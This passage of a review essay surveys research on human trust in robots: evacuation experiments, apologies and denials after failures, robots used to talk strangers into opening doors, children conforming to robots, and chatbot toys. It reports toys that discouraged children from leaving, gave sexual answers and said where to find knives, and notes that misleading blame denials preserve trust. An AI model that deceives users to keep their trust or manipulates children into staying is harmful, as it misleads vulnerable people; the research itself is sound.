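"Because I am a robot" has the form of a reason but gives the participant no new information. About twice as many people followed the robot when it gave this message as when it gave none. Neither this increase nor the one for the plain invitation was statistically significant, but with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The increases for the last two messages were significant.

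Even the most persuasive message gave people little useful information. The two exits were equally far away, so people who followed the robot because it said it knew the closest one gained nothing over those who followed the crowd. The robot had also just shown them that it was bad at navigating the building. Nayyar and colleagues did not test a robot that pointed to a worse exit, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations help people distinguish good guidance from bad. But they did find that a robot can gain followers with a sentence that designers could give to any robot, however unreliable.

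A longer explanation did not help. In a second experiment, the robot described the emergency, said it knew the exits and explained that it had used a camera to find a clear one. Of the people given this explanation, 39% followed the robot, compared with 42% of those given a short message about the closest exit. The long version also added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

The most careful recent test of whether an honest description of a machine's weaknesses helps people calibrate their trust concerns AI advice, not robots. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 adults in the United Kingdom to judge an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Five groups received different introductions to the system. The fullest included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer,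 even though the skin was the same. Everyone then rated the AI on 15 cases, seeing its cancer score, a score for how reliable that answer was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

The warning had no clear effect on people's general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences that existed before the study. It did affect their ratings of individual cases, but inconsistently. When the researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group with the least information on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The cases that people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, and the introductions added about 3%.

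People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they never found out whether the AI had been right, so they had little to learn from. The owner of a household robot can usually see whether the dishes are clean, and might calibrate their trust better. The result is more relevant to robots whose work is hard to check, such as those that inspect pipes or monitor patients overnight.

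Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with the AI's measured performance, but some research on explanations makes no such comparison. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for example, relies on users' own judgement of whether their trust matches the system's performance. Users may misjudge this. The volunteers who followed a lost robot through smoke would probably have said that their trust matched the robot's performance.

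### Apologies and unearned trust

Trust repair is what a robot says or does to restore trust after a failure. The right response may depend on the kind of failure. Perkins, Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, distinguish competence violations, in which the robot does a task badly or not at all, from integrity violations, in which it deliberately acts against the person's interests. A robot that apologises for dropping a cup admits a fault it might be able to correct, whereas one that apologises for cheating admits that it meant to cheat. After cheating, the robot might therefore keep more trust by denying responsibility, if people believe the denial.

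The evidence from robots only partly fits this pattern. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) review earlier experiments in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* and conclude that explanations, apologies and promises to improve restore trust most consistently. But in a simulated hospital, Mangalindan and colleagues found that denial preserved high trust better than an apology did, even though the robot's failure to deliver medicine was a competence violation.

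Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, examined a violation closer to cheating. A small humanoid robot partnered with participants in a guessing game, then became rude and started playing against them. Participants' trust in its morality fell significantly, but their trust in its performance did not. Trust recovered after the robot apologised and behaved well again. The researchers could analyse data from only 14 people, and they did not test the apology separately from the better behaviour or compare it with a denial. Still, participants seem to have judged the robot's character partly separately from its skill, which is sensible when a partner is skilful but unpleasant.

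For calibrating trust, whether a robot's denial of blame is true matters more than how much trust it preserves. A delivery robot that blames a locked door helps people judge it fairly if someone did lock the door, but if the robot took a wrong turn, it keeps their trust by misleading them. A sincere apology can also mislead people if they take it as a sign that the robot will do better.

Perkins and colleagues provide direct evidence of this risk. In an online game, a robot searched a building for targets that either earned or lost points. In each of ten rounds, participants decided whether to accept the robot's results before seeing them. One robot gained points every round, and another lost points every round. After the third round, the researchers gave each robot a message that did not match its performance.

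| Robot | Message after round three | Accepted its results before | Accepted its results after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gained points | It would not identify targets accurately next round | 23 people | 13 people |
| Always lost points | It was sorry and would do better next round | 10 people | 18 people |

Both messages made people's choices worse. In the following round, the good robot gained 300 points and the bad one lost another 100. The effect was short-lived because participants began ignoring the robots' messages after about two rounds. These are preliminary results from small groups, and the researchers reported no statistical test. But they show how a message can move reliance in the wrong direction for both good and bad robots, and that a few rounds of clear feedback may be enough to correct it. An owner who only occasionally sees the results of a robot's work would take much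 longer to notice the mistake.

People may forgive a robot without fully regaining confidence in its ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with a four-legged robot that fetched the bricks. Average trust rose to 76.5 out of 100 when the robot succeeded and fell to 57.0 when it failed. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, in which the robot counted the remaining bricks, the same response recovered 38% of the lost trust.

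The robot had given no new evidence of its ability, so nothing people had seen justified any recovery in how capable they thought it was. Most of the recovery in trust came from ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was, which ended at nearly 80, higher than before the first task. Ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. An overall trust score combines the two, so it overstates how much confidence people regained in the robot's work. Every participant saw the apology, so there was no comparison group, and some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time.

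An apology is more useful when it shows that the robot has identified what went wrong. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this with 54 people who each solved six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles the robot failed by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or closing its gripper on nothing and carrying on as if it held a piece. It responded in one of three ways: it ignored the failure; it said that something could have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any corrections needed; or it named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was missing or out of place, fixed the problem itself.

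When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it showed any awareness of the failure. Trust did not differ reliably between the vague statement and the full diagnosis and repair. When the robot froze, showing awareness made no reliable difference to trust, perhaps because there was nothing to fix and many people took the pause for ordinary processing. In interviews, some people said they were glad to help a robot that asked, while others thought it should have fixed its own mistake.

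Part of this extra trust was deserved. A robot that repairs its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, and even a vague warning is useful if the robot gives it only when something has gone wrong. Suppose a robot fails at 20 out of 100 tasks, warns people about 18 of those failures and never raises a false alarm. It gives no warning after the other 82 tasks, 2 of which are failures, so the chance that it has failed when it gives no warning is about 2.4%. If it gave warnings at random, that chance would still be 20%.

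People would need experience with both robots to tell them apart, because the warnings would sound identical. In the experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, and the robot then admitted some failures and ignored others. Promises carry a similar risk but are easier to check. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lost more trust when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing.

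Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings but did not measure reliance, so it is uncertain how people would behave around a robot that usually admits its mistakes. People might reasonably check its work less often and then miss the failures the robot doesn't detect.

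## Robots that asked strangers for entry, secrets and bets

Warnings and honest apologies help people judge a robot only if whoever controls it wants them to judge it accurately, and a thief or fraudster wants them to misjudge it. Security specialists call it social engineering when someone gets information or access by manipulating people instead of breaking locks or software. Researchers ran experiments in a student residence, a treasure hunt and a private house to test whether robots can get information or access by asking for it.

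### A robot at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot beside the locked doors of two Harvard student residences on evenings in March 2016. A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" The doors closed too fast for the robot to follow someone through, so it got in only if somebody held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users.

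In some trials the robot waited inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. The study included 72 trials with 108 people, who had no contact with the researchers until afterwards.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let the plain robot out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
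| Let the plain robot in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let the delivery robot in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies made a large difference to people who were alone. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies. But a box of cookies is very weak evidence that a robot has permission to enter, since anyone can buy cookies.

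Booth and colleagues expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, but concluded that people were equally likely to do either. The experiment was too small to establish that. People let the robot out at about twice the rate they let it in, and with only 26 people, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

In 15 trials somebody mentioned, at the door or in the interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. In the other 57 trials, people helped 51% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interview questions may have inflated it. Interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, which invites the main reason rather than a list of worries. Some people may also have thought of a bomb only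 after the robot was inside.

Booth and colleagues count every time the robot got in as overtrust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk. A student who really suspects a bomb does not hold this belief. Such students may have thought a bomb was possible but very unlikely, or may have left the problem to the security guard on duty.

The students at the door also bore only a small part of the risk. Suppose a residence has 400 people, and the robot has a 1% chance of stealing things worth 2,000 in total. The expected loss is 20 for the building but only 20/400, or 0.05, for the student at the door. If the awkwardness of refusing is as bad for the student as losing 1, a selfish student who estimates the risk correctly will still let the robot in, so better information about the robot would not change the choice.

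### A treasure hunt with a bet at the end

At the residences, people met the robot for a few seconds. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), Aroyo, Rea and colleagues gave a robot more time to gain people's trust. They left 61 participants, one at a time, in a room with the humanoid robot iCub. Each had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and would win €7.50 for finding them all.

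The robot first chatted with participants for a few minutes and asked them private questions of the kind fraudsters use. During the hunt, participants could touch its torso to get a hint, and the hints were always reliable. If they found all five eggs, the robot told them about a sixth. They could keep their €7.50 or bet it on finding the sixth egg, which would double the prize to €15. If they failed, they would lose everything.

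Participants disclosed sensitive information, almost always searched where the robot pointed, and took the bet if they had found the five eggs. Aroyo and colleagues attribute this to the trust and rapport participants built with the robot. This explanation is plausible for the bet but less so for the disclosures, because the robot asked its private questions before it had given any hints. People may answer such questions in any friendly chat, or assume that a university will protect what they say. Participants' trust in the hints was well calibrated, since the hints were right.

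The bet pays on average if the chance of finding the sixth egg is above 50%. *Expectations Vs. Reality* (Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the game in which 15 people took the bet and seven won. Their average winnings were €15 × 7/15 = €7, 50 cents less than if they had all kept their money. Fifteen people are too few for a precise estimate of the odds, but the bet was not obviously foolish. Neither version compared the robot's offer with the same offer from a person or a written notice, and people who have just found five eggs may want to look for another whoever suggests it.

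The later version tested whether faults would make people more careful. The robot's voice became distorted, its arm stopped abruptly while pointing, one spoken hint came out as noise, and finally it slumped forward with a loud electrical sound and restarted. Of the 63 people whose results the researchers analysed, only 22 noticed all four faults. Trust was not clearly lower than in the original game, and all 15 people who finished took the bet. The other 48 ran out of time, so it is unknown whether they would have taken it.

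People had good reason to keep trusting the hints, because none of the faults made a hint wrong. Even when the speech turned to noise, the correct words appeared on a screen behind the robot. After each fault, the robot explained to about half of the participants what had gone wrong, for example by saying that it had trouble moving. These people asked for an average of 9.7 hints, compared with 12.3 for those who heard no explanation. The hints were equally good in both groups, so the explanations seem to have discouraged people from using help that still worked.

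### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) used more obvious faults. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house run by the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a household robot greeted them. The robot worked smoothly for some participants, but for others it carried out their choices incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way.

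The robot then asked the participant to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account.

People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they obeyed it about as often as the one without faults. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. This can't be a share of the 40 participants, since 35 would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%, but it matches 143 of the robot's 160 total requests.

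Whether people refused depended more on the request. Salem and colleagues found that whether an act could be undone significantly affected people's willingness to do it. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice on the plant. If people carried out 143 requests in total, they carried out 116 of the other 120, or 97%, and were much more reluctant to damage the plant. Booth and colleagues wrote that nobody in Salem's experiment breached digital privacy, but Salem's team mentions breaches of privacy among the consequences of obeying.

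### Why low ratings did not reduce obedience

A robot that drives the wrong way is bad at driving, but pouring juice into a plant requires no skill from the robot, because the person does the pouring. The person needs to know whether the friend would want it done. A clumsy robot could still be passing on the friend's wishes correctly, so people could rate it as unreliable and do what it asked without contradicting themselves. One participant expected the robot's programmers to have made it "do the right thing", which is trust in the programmers rather than in the robot's driving.

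Many people also seem to have acted without considering what they thought of the robot. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into overlapping categories. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Eight referred to being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. The researchers asked for explanations only afterwards, so some people may have said they were following instructions because they could think of no better excuse.

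People may do what a robot asks even after stopping to think about it. *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, describes a participant whose robot supervisor, after an earlier error, told them to add sausage to a pot when the available ingredient was a mushroom. The participant asked aloud whether the robot was wrong, checked the recipe again and put the wrong ingredient in. Aroyo's thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes an experiment in which a very humanlike robot made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but eventually gave in, and they held the robot morally responsible.

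Salem's study may also have missed a difference because, as in Georgia Tech's staged fire, so many people obeyed that there was little room for one to appear. If 19 out of 20 people obeyed the working robot and 16 out of 20 obeyed the faulty one, the gap could easily be chance. Faults may therefore still affect obedience, but by too little for a study of 40 people to detect.

In Booth's experiment, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot, but the correlation was only 0.38, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. Among people who were alone, 19% opened the door for the plain robot and 76% for the delivery robot, yet the two groups reported almost the same average trust (3.10 and 3.06 out of 5). The trust question was about autonomous systems in general, so it could have missed a difference in trust in this particular robot, but it would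 still be a poor way to predict who needed protection.

These results show that calibration has limited effect if it changes only people's beliefs. Visitors already knew that the Hertfordshire robot was unreliable, so telling them would have added nothing. A warning about the request would have been more useful, for example that the robot could not determine whether its owner wanted the letters. Even such a warning works only if people think about it when they act.

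### Politeness, curiosity, low stakes and the university

Researchers who treat obedience as trust, including in the evacuation experiments, have to rule out other motives such as politeness. Refusing a robot that says "please" may feel rude, and Booth and colleagues suggest that people might admit a robot for this reason even if they know it is a security risk. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half of participants continued a tedious task on a robot's orders after saying they wanted to stop. But politeness can't explain why people at Harvard let a robot in much more often when it carried cookies, unless they also thought its request was legitimate.

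The evidence on authority is contradictory. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people were more likely to obey a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they were more likely to obey a robot without authority.

Curiosity probably explains why some people let the robot in. Groups often laughed and discussed how strange or "cool" it was, and one student admitted letting the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Some of Salem's participants said the experience was so new that they would have done anything the robot asked. This motive should weaken as robots become ordinary, although people used to delivery robots may hold the door without looking at them.

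The stakes were also low, at least in the treasure hunt and the house. Several people in the later treasure hunt said the prize was worth much less than they earned in an hour. Washburn and colleagues tried to raise the stakes with a robot that led students around a university library to deliver packages. It stopped at an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound, and nobody opened the door. This was partly because the robot only beeped, and several students didn't know what it wanted. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down.

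The library robot also stopped outside a room that looked private. When the packages had no labels, 2 of 11 people on their own took one inside, while both groups did. When the packages carried the name of someone in an office there, 5 of 7 people on their own went in. The numbers are tiny, but as in the Harvard results, people on their own were cautious until they had a reason for the errand, and groups needed less of a reason.

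The most serious objection to Salem's and Aroyo's results is that their participants, who had agreed to take part in research, may have trusted the university rather than the robot. The same trust may have reassured the evacuation volunteers. Booth's participants had not agreed to take part in research, so they couldn't have been obeying an experimenter, but they may still have relied on the university to keep dangerous robots off its grounds. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem in a laboratory. The researchers told participants that the experiment was over, and then a robot rolled in with a tablet inviting them to answer a voluntary 300-question survey.

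In most experiments, researchers ask people whether they trusted the robot, which is a leading question. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) instead asked why people would comply with a robot's request. In one of their studies, 50 people read about three requests from an unfamiliar robot and said what they would do. They then answered again, assuming that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had sent the robot.

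| Robot's request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it out of the building during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 32% | 44% |

Many people said they would follow the robot in a fire because they wouldn't know where else to go, which is a reason to rely on it without trusting it. In an earlier study with videos, some people made up a legitimate purpose for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. Weerawardhana and colleagues think that handing over identification is the best of the three tests of trust because people have something to lose and a real choice. But it is easy to refuse a request that is only imagined, and people may overestimate how well they would resist a real one. Salem had likewise been convinced that common sense would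 keep people from doing what her robot asked.

These experiments have few direct replications, and one attempt was too small to be conclusive. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues ran a simplified version of Salem's experiment with students at Carnegie Mellon University, apparently with about three people in each group. People obeyed working and faulty robots about equally often, but hesitated more with faulty ones and looked to the researchers for confirmation, especially before throwing away a full bottle of soap. In *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) warn that robot researchers have relied too heavily on psychology, a field in which many well-known findings have failed to replicate. The exact rates in all three main experiments therefore deserve less confidence than the general finding that some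 people will do what an unfamiliar or faulty robot asks.

### Checks that don't depend on suspicion

Harvard had put up signs at the doors telling students not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week before the experiment it had emailed all of them about thieves who got in this way. Booth and colleagues think people would be more careful after hearing of a real break-in by a robot, but did not test this. Human strangers can also easily follow people through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The robot's success may therefore reflect a general weakness of doors that rely on people to keep others out.

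One student asked the plain robot whether it had "swipe", meaning an access card. It ignored the question and repeated its request, and the student's group let it in. According to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, only one person considered whether the robot had authorisation. Booth and colleagues recommend that security systems check the credentials of both the robot and anyone operating it remotely. With such a check, passers-by would no longer decide whether the robot gets in.

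Weerawardhana and colleagues recommend telling people in advance, by email or on signs, that they may meet a robot, and labelling the robot so that people can contact the person responsible. This would help when that person is honest. But the Robot Grub robot had a label too, and its invented company had a website. Some of Weerawardhana's participants saw this problem, and one pointed out that a robot claiming to come from a specialist "could be lying". The information has to come from a source the robot's controller can't alter, such as a list that the building's staff keep.

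The same is true of a robot that people know well. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers took control of household robots and of a remotely operated surgical robot. A family may have good reason to trust a robot that has worked well for two years, but anyone who takes it over inherits that trust. Confirming something on the robot's own screen would be no protection, because the intruder could control the screen too, so a guest whom a robot asks to throw away unopened letters would do better to phone the friend.

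Independent checks such as card readers, which don't depend on what a robot says, are more important when robots converse through language models. Booth's robot had only a few fixed replies and could not answer the question about an access card. A robot with a language model could give a fluent answer, true or false, and people might accept it as evidence. Experiments with scripted robots can't show how often people would do so.

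## Children, patients and older people who depend on a robot

A small child or a patient with dementia may not think to check a robot's instructions, whereas a guest who doubts them can phone the robot's owner. Someone who can't get out of bed alone may have no other help if they stop using the robot. Kok and Soh consider overtrust especially undesirable in healthcare and education, where many users face one of these problems.

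### From overtrust to vulnerability

The philosopher Annette Baier set out the best-known account of trust as vulnerability in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. In her view, to trust someone is to leave something you value in their care, which gives them the power to harm it. You accept this because you don't expect them to use that power. A parent who leaves a baby with a sitter can't remove all the risk without removing the freedom the sitter needs to look after the baby.

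Anyone who depends on a robot accepts some risk of harm, and people whose trust is well calibrated know roughly how much. People who overtrust the robot face more risk than they know about, and they can't have agreed to the extra risk. The harm depends on whether they can catch the robot's errors and whether they could manage without it. Children, patients and frail older people often can't do either. The same amount of overtrust therefore harms them most, which supports an ethical argument that the people who make and control robots owe them the most care.

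Suppose a robot gives one medication reminder a day and gets 5% of them wrong, while its user thinks it gets 1% wrong. Over a year, the user expects about 4 errors but gets about 18. A user who knows their pills and catches nine errors in ten will act on about two wrong reminders, while a user who can't catch any will act on all 18.

The argument covers only harm from misjudging the robot, but people can be vulnerable even when they judge it correctly. Someone with a carer in the next room may be right to refuse a mediocre robot that someone with no other help should accept. The second person may know exactly how unreliable the robot is, in which case a better robot or a human carer would help them but better information wouldn't.

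Age and illness are only rough guides to who needs protection. A retired pharmacist may be better at checking a medication robot than her middle-aged son. With young children, a parent often decides to trust the robot, while the child bears the risk.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject the argument's starting point, because they think people can rely on machines but can't trust them. By "rely" they mean counting on something, which is a state of mind, while robot researchers use "reliance" for an observable act. Baier herself distinguished trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill.

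Mark Ryan applied this reasoning to AI in his 2020 article *In AI We Trust*. He argued that an AI system has no feelings towards its users and can't be held responsible for what it does, so people can only rely on it, not trust it. C. Thi Nguyen takes a different view in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He argues that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job, as a climber does with a rope. The climber doesn't think the rope cares about her, but her life depends on it so completely that "reliance" seems too weak a word.

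A child who falls because an exoskeleton failed is hurt just as badly whether or not trust requires goodwill. Most robot research doesn't depend on the answer either, because Lee and See's definition of trust, as an expectation that an agent will help, doesn't mention goodwill. But the distinction between relying on a robot's abilities and believing in its goodwill does affect what kind of mistake people are making. A child might know that a toy often gets facts wrong and still believe that it will keep a secret because it likes her. More accurate information about its error rate would not correct that belief.

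The distinction also affects who is to blame. If a robot can't betray anyone, a person who feels betrayed by one may have a legitimate complaint against the company that made it or the relative who set it up. The sceptics' view is most useful here, because it lets people judge the machine's reliability separately from whether those who control it deserve trust in Baier's sense. But many people feel that a robot cares about them, and telling them that this isn't really trust doesn't make them safer.

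### Robotic exoskeletons for children

A robotic exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears on their arms or legs to help them move. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, describe two ways families might overtrust one. A parent might let a child climb a jungle gym, believing the exoskeleton will prevent a fall, which it can't do. A patient might overexert themselves because they think the device has restored a lost ability.

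People can also take enough extra risks to cancel out a real safety benefit. If a device halves a child's chance of falling on each flight of stairs, but the child then climbs three times as many flights, the number of falls rises by 50%.

When Borenstein and colleagues wrote, exoskeletons could help only with slow walking in controlled conditions. The fastest reached about 0.7 metres per second, half of normal walking speed, and one manufacturer warned users not to wear its devices for sports or on stairs. Parents might overlook such limits because they are busy or have high hopes for the treatment, and children, especially teenagers, might deliberately test those limits.

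In January 2017, researchers asked 97 parents of children with movement disabilities how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton. About 53% said they would typically trust the child, and 9% said they would do so completely. Another 22% had some concern but would also trust the child, and 16% were somewhat or very concerned. The researchers concluded that overtrust may be a problem because the first two groups made up 62% of the parents.

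This conclusion goes beyond the evidence because the question was about the child. A parent might trust a careful ten-year-old to stop at the bottom of the stairs and ask for help. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the question was worded this way but argue that the answers show how parents view the child and machine together.

When parents in the survey selected the activities their child would try in an exoskeleton, 102 of the 185 selections were for running, climbing or jumping, which the devices could not safely support. A parent who predicts that a child will try to climb has foreseen a danger. The parent would be overtrusting the exoskeleton only if they also thought it could safely support climbing, and parents were not asked what they thought the device could do.

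The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups and were surprised to get enough answers in two days. About three quarters of the parents were men, about two thirds had a master's degree or higher, and 75% said their child had already used an exoskeleton, which seems high for such expensive equipment. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't rule out that some people had answered more than once. They describe it as a pilot study, and the 62% figure is best treated as a reason to do a more rigorous study.

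The answers about warnings are more useful to designers. When asked how the device should alert them to a risky situation, 46% of parents chose a phone call or text message, which would probably arrive too late to prevent a fall. About 14% wanted the exoskeleton to stop working, but that could itself cause serious harm if the child was climbing. Some parents understood the dangers well. One worried that the device would give her daughter "false confidence", and another that the frame would injure her daughter if she fell.

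### Children who agree with robots

Children may also accept what a robot tells them even when they can see it is wrong. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a method the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants look at a line and say which of three others has the same length. The answer is obvious, but several actors posing as participants answer first, and in most rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group in 32% of those rounds.

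Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. They tested 60 adults, who did the task alone, with three human actors or with the robots, and 43 children aged seven to nine at a school in Plymouth, England, who did it alone or with the robots. Each person judged 18 sets of lines, and the actors or robots gave wrong answers to 12 of them.

Adults made significantly more mistakes when the human actors were wrong, but not when the robots were wrong. Children did make more mistakes when the robots were wrong. When the robots were right, children made no more mistakes than children working alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

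In the 12 critical rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That figure excludes correct answers, so it isn't the share of all answers in which children followed the robots. Some wrong answers would also have matched by chance, because there were only two wrong lines to choose from. If children who erred without the robots' influence picked each line equally often, the 26% of wrong answers that didn't match imply another 26% that matched by chance. The robots probably caused the rest, about 48% of the wrong answers.

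The children may have been deferring to the adult in the room. The experimenter called the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop, made eye contact with each one and treated them much like the other participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the concern remains, since robots outside the lab also belong to someone and could pass on their owner's influence. This reply is convincing as a warning about companies and schools that use robots with children, but weaker as evidence that children trust the robots themselves.

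Vollmer and colleagues did not test children alongside a group of their peers, so it isn't clear whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment in which 42% of six- to eight-year-olds and 85% of three- to five-year-olds gave in to three classmates. These are shares of children, so they can't be compared with the 74%, but they suggest children too young for Vollmer's experiment may be even easier to influence.

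Children who agree with a group aloud don't always believe what they say. In another experiment described in the same paper, children repeated a group of adults' wrong answer about which line was longest, but relied on their own eyes when they needed the longest piece to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Vollmer's study also answered aloud, so they may have privately known the right answer. *Who will you imitate?*, a study of an imitation game in a school, found that children copied a robot's odd movements less than they later said they had. The researchers suspect that, when asked, the children gave the answer they thought was "right". A robot may therefore influence what children say more than what they do.

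Teenagers can give in to a robot on questions harder than comparing lines. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students, aged about 16, solve a geometry problem with a robot, using material they had recently studied. In the last part of the problem, one angle was twice as large as another, and every student had produced evidence for the correct solution. The robot then gave up to six arguments that the angle was four times as large, such as that it looked that way. One of two experimenters in the room was choosing the robot's lines, but the students had been told that both were there to watch for technical problems and hand out a questionnaire.

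Three students agreed with the robot immediately, eleven agreed after a debate and eight did not agree. Thus 14 of the 22 (64%) accepted the wrong answer, but with so few students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. Nineteen of the students were male, all 22 were from one class, and none debated the problem with a human partner for comparison.

The children in Vollmer's experiment probably agreed with the robots to fit in, since they had no reason to think the robots could see better than they could. The students, however, had reason to think the robot might know more geometry than they did. Changing your mind after hearing an argument is usually a good habit, even though it means a student will sometimes be persuaded by a bad one. But as the debate went on, students who eventually agreed seemed to become less certain of their own answer and more trusting of the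 robot. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that robots should signal uncertainty when their information is less reliable, which would help only if the robot could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

### Toys that talk through chatbots

Young children can now have open-ended conversations with stuffed animals and small robots that run on language models. In *AI Toys Are Entering Early Childhood*, Aniefuna describes how University of Cambridge researchers observed children aged three to five talking to one of these toys, a plush robot called Gabbo. When a three-year-old said he was sad, Gabbo replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. It reminded a five-year-old to keep to its interaction guidelines after she kissed it and said she loved it.

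A caring adult would not have given either reply, though neither was dangerous. A toy that can chat about dinosaurs seems to be a good listener, and a three-year-old cannot know that it may not recognise sadness. In Michigan Public (2025), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay warns that such toys create "false trust and friendship" and says it is ridiculous to expect young children to protect themselves.

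The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund has tested AI toys two years in a row. Its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warned of disturbing conversations. An extract in FlowingData (2025) describes one toy that discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. When testers said they had to go, two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

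In 2026 the group tested seven toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, a panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda, which costs $120, listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

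This makes the toys hard for parents to judge. A parent who tries one for five minutes will see it at its safest, and may wrongly assume it stays that safe when a child talks to it for what may be an hour. To find the problem, the parent would have to talk to the toy for as long as a child would, about the things a child might bring up.

The tests show what two toys can say to adults who are looking for faults, but not how often children get such answers or act on them. However, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested three other AI toys and rated the overall risk of such toys "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its reasons included attachment and privacy.

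Better software could fix some of these problems, but a toy that seems hurt when a child leaves, to keep her playing, may be working as its maker intended. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues consider whether a robot that seems empathetic deceives people. One view is that people deceive themselves, since they will attribute feelings to almost anything. Aroyo and colleagues reply that designers know about this tendency and have to allow for it, so they can be responsible for deception through negligence as well as on purpose.

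Baier argued that trust is morally sound only if it would survive each side knowing why the other can be counted on. An adult who enjoys a robot's sympathetic manner while knowing that a program produces it passes this test. A child who stays with a toy because she thinks it will be lonely would lose her reason for staying if she understood how it worked. Pretending is a normal part of play, and children have always worried about their teddy bears' feelings. A robot toy differs from a teddy bear in that its manufacturer can gain from the child's worry while she plays.

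### A healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory

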